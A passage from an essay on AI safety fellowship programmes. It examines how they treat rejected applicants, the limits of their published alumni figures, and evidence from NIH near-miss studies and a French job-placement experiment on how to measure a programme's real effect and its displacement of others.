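Almost all the rejection letters encouraged people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot. The BlueDot recommendation is good advice for a beginner but no use to someone who has already taken the courses and reached the final round. Several organisations sent only a few generic sentences.

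Other programmes handled rejections much better. MATS sends different rejection letters at different stages, and one person who reached the third stage got long feedback on a work test, much of it written by a language model. ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, has seven versions of its letter. It puts applicants who narrowly missed a place on a waiting list, directs people who applied to the wrong track to a more suitable one, and invites overqualified applicants to teach. Horizon's Career Accelerator, a policy programme, invites its strongest rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington and puts them on lists it shares with employers.

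Redirecting rejected applicants probably helps most when they applied to the wrong track. If a technical fellowship refers a lawyer to a governance fellowship with empty places, she displaces no one and the field gains a fellow. Referring a narrowly rejected applicant to another crowded technical fellowship mostly changes which capable person misses out.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests letting applicants who were narrowly rejected go straight to an interview at a similar programme, or sharing a database of promising candidates. Kairos is building such a database, called Talent Commons, which will include only people who consent. Such a system would save time by sparing applicants from repeating the early rounds, but programmes would have to trust each other's judgement, and a mistaken rejection note could hurt an applicant's chances at other programmes.

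### What alumni figures leave out

Programmes publish much more about the people they accept. The figures are high:

| Group | People counted | What they went on to do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 survey responses | 78% doing alignment or control research | MATS |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | – | 80% working in AI safety | *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* |
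| Nine fellowships | 647 profiles | About 80% working in AI safety | *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* |
| Anthropic, first cohort | 10 to 15 fellows | Over 80% wrote papers, over 40% joined the company | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, all cohorts | Over 200 fellows | Over 65% published, over 35% of past cohorts joined the company | Anthropic |

The first row comes from a 2024 MATS survey that 46% of alumni answered (about 72 of an estimated 157). Of those who answered, 56 (78%) said they were doing this research. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the others were doing it and 90% if all of them were. The true share is surely between these, and probably below 78%, because people whose careers have gone well are more willing to fill in such surveys.

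A later MATS survey, from 2025, has the same problem and some others. In its table of 106 alumni, about 95% work at AI safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies. Both figures can be right only if at least three-quarters of the alumni are counted in both groups, and the commentary beside the table gives the share at safety organisations as "50–80%+". The commentary also lists professional connections and a stronger CV as the most mentioned benefits, but research and technical skill had the most mentions, with 32, ahead of a stronger CV with 30 and connections with 24.

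Chris Clay's comparison covers more programmes but only people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety and judged each case by eye, partly with AI tools, so he calls the 80% figure "directional". He also found that 11% of alumni did another fellowship afterwards (7% at MATS and 20% at ERA). These people may have taken a place from another applicant twice. In a reply to a reader, he estimated that about 30 of the 647 people worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

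Anthropic's first cohort had room for 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, so "over 40%" could mean as few as five. The later figures are lower, but recent fellows have had less time to publish, so the drop doesn't show that the programme got worse.

Even perfect alumni figures wouldn't measure a programme's effect. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows go on to work in AI safety. If 70 of them would have done so anyway, the fellowship brought 10 people into the field, but if 20 would have, it brought in 60. Selective programmes choose skilled and determined people, many of whom would probably have found another way in.

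Some alumni surveys ask whether participants' work would have happened without the programme. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to the audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, cited a survey in which 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean only a small chance.

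Laura Thomas-Walters, who wrote the audit, notes that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She thinks people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is reasonable, but people willing to work unpaid can still struggle to find a mentor, so some of them may have needed MATS as much as anyone.

Kidd mainly answered that MATS exists to get talented people into the field faster, and he never claimed that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. In the same survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Getting people in sooner has some value, but if Maya gets a job six months earlier and Tom would have held it during those months, the field gains only the difference between her work and his over that time.

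New organisations are a stronger argument for MATS. Kidd quoted Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo would not exist without the programme. If Hobbhahn is right, MATS created jobs where some of these chains could end.

### People just above and just below the line

To measure what a fellowship does for its fellows, we need to know what similar people did without it. Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison group or followed up the people it rejected. No public study of AI safety fellowships seems to have done so since. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, said it would aim to include a comparison for its next cohort.

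The programmes already have most of what they would need. Thomas-Walters proposes a **regression discontinuity** design, which compares people on either side of an admission cutoff:

1. Take applicants' selection scores and find the score that decided who got in.
2. Look up what people on both sides were doing 18 months later, for example on LinkedIn.
3. Draw one line through the results for people below the cutoff and another through the results for people above it.
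4. Measure the jump between the lines at the cutoff.

Suppose 75% of applicants who barely got into a fellowship are working in AI safety after 18 months, compared with 60% of those who barely missed. Because the two groups were almost identical when they applied, the fellowship probably caused most of the 15-point gap.

Some evidence suggests that small differences in score mean little. The audit cites a senior researcher who went back over his ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out strongest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". A programme with a cutoff between the two would have rejected one of them.

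Small sample sizes are a serious obstacle. A simple comparison needs about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 75% and 60%. MATS put 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and some of them may have got in later. With 63 people in each group, the comparison would be likely to detect only a gap of at least about 23 points. Programmes would have to combine several rounds or pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends.

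MATS also has no single cutoff for its final offers, because each mentor ranks a different group of applicants. A study could compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first person on that mentor's waiting list. This would be less reliable than a comparison based on scores, because mentors may choose between close candidates for reasons that also affect the candidates' later careers.

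Kidd objected mainly to choosing fellows at random from the best applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and he fears that even one weaker cohort would be a serious loss when powerful AI may be only years away. Looking up what past applicants went on to do instead would avoid both problems, though programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

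A person who works with ML4Good raised a better objection to the near-miss design. In a group of 15, he expects the top three to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and none of the three was ever close to rejection. Thomas-Walters, answering a similar point from another commenter, argued that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help. Both claims may be right, but a comparison at the cutoff can't test either one, because it measures only the programme's effect on the last people it admits. That estimate is useful for deciding whether to expand from 60 places to 70, but not for deciding whether the programme should exist.

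Even a small programme can follow the people it rejects. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* compares 55 fellows of a programme for early-career cancer researchers with 47 unsuccessful applicants. Their publications and grants came from public records, so nobody had to answer a survey. However, the comparison included all the unsuccessful applicants instead of only those near a cutoff, so any advantage the fellows had may partly reflect the programme having chosen stronger applicants.

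### Near misses in American medical research

The best evidence on applicants who narrowly miss out comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. Reviewers score each application for the agency's standard grant, the R01, and the NIH mostly funds those that score better than a cutoff.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They suggest the effect was small because scientists who missed out found money elsewhere.

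This seems good for rejected applicants, but someone else might otherwise have received the other money. If a near miss wins a foundation grant, another scientist may lose it, and that scientist doesn't appear in the comparison. Similarly, a MATS near miss who took a place at Astra would displace another applicant. A study might find that MATS made little difference to the near miss, but overlook the displaced applicant.

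*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with those who narrowly won one. It used applications from 1990 to 2005 by scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The two groups were indistinguishable beforehand on every measure checked, including earlier publications.

The applicants who narrowly missed out were more likely to leave. Wang and colleagues put the chance that a single early near miss would drive a scientist out of the NIH system for good within a decade at 12.6%. These applicants had years of training and a research record, and some may have continued their research with other funding or in industry.

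Among those who remained, the near misses did better. Both groups published about the same number of papers per person, but in the first five years 16.1% of the near misses' papers were in the top 5% of their field and year by citations, compared with 13.3% of the near winners' papers. The near misses' papers also received 18.8% more citations on average in the first five years and 11% more in the next five.

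Wang and colleagues tested whether the near misses did better only because the weaker ones had left, which would raise the average of the rest. They removed near winners until the same share of each group remained, choosing those with the fewest hits and the most papers to raise the near winners' hit rate as much as possible. The near misses still did better. They conclude that failure itself probably improved some people's work, perhaps by making them try harder, though they found no direct evidence of how. Their regression discontinuity estimates are consistent with this but only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

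By a crude measure, the better work of the near misses who stayed would roughly make up for the loss to science of those who left. If each group starts with 100 people, all the near winners stay and 12.6% of the near misses leave, and everyone who stays writes ten papers, then the near winners write 1,000 papers with 133 hits and the near misses write 874 with 141.

Rejected fellowship applicants may fare worse than the scientists in the NIH study, who already had jobs and research records. Most of the scientists who stayed seem to have found funding soon, since near misses received only $0.27 million less from the NIH over the first five years. An undergraduate whom MATS rejects has no laboratory to return to, and a good programmer can earn far more outside the field. The study therefore doesn't show that rejection helps people who apply to these programmes.

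### An experiment that counted the displaced

A near-miss study can also overstate a programme's effect on the field. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for 100 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get 50. With it, the fellows get 75 and the near misses get 25. A near-miss study would show a gap of 50 percentage points, even though the fellowship added no one to the field.

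Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the post. Tracking applicants who were narrowly rejected helps to check the first condition but not the second.

*Job Placement and Displacement* (Crepon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) reports a large experiment in France that measured displacement directly. In the programme it studied, advisers helped young graduates who had trouble finding work to search for openings, write CVs and prepare for interviews. At the time, 17.5% of people aged 15 to 30 in France were unemployed, compared with 9.2% of the whole population.

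The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local job markets a share of eligible job seekers to help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Within each market, they then chose at random who would get the help. This let them compare job seekers who got no help in markets where others did with job seekers in markets where nobody did. If helping some people hurt the rest, the first group would do worse than the second.

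In a made-up example, 40% of job seekers find a stable job in towns where nobody gets help. In towns where half of them get help, 46% of those who get help and 38% of the others find one. An ordinary trial within the second kind of town would show a gain of eight percentage points. But 42% of all job seekers there find a stable job, so the true overall gain is only two points.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* reports that, after eight months, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job. But the advantage soon faded, and it came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no help. This displacement was worst in weak job markets and where graduates competed mainly with other graduates. Overall, the programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

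Juniors in AI safety are in a similar position, since they are well educated and compete mostly with each other for a limited number of posts. If a fellowship only gives its fellows a better CV and more contacts, it may have much the same effect as the French programme. But fellowships also teach people to do research, and a better researcher produces more in the same post. A few fellows also go on to create posts, which interview advice is unlikely to achieve.

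The experiment would be hard to repeat in AI safety because applicants from all over the world compete for the same jobs, so no part of the market would be unaffected. Thomas-Walters suggests an easier method, which is to ask hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else reached the final round and what they would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied.
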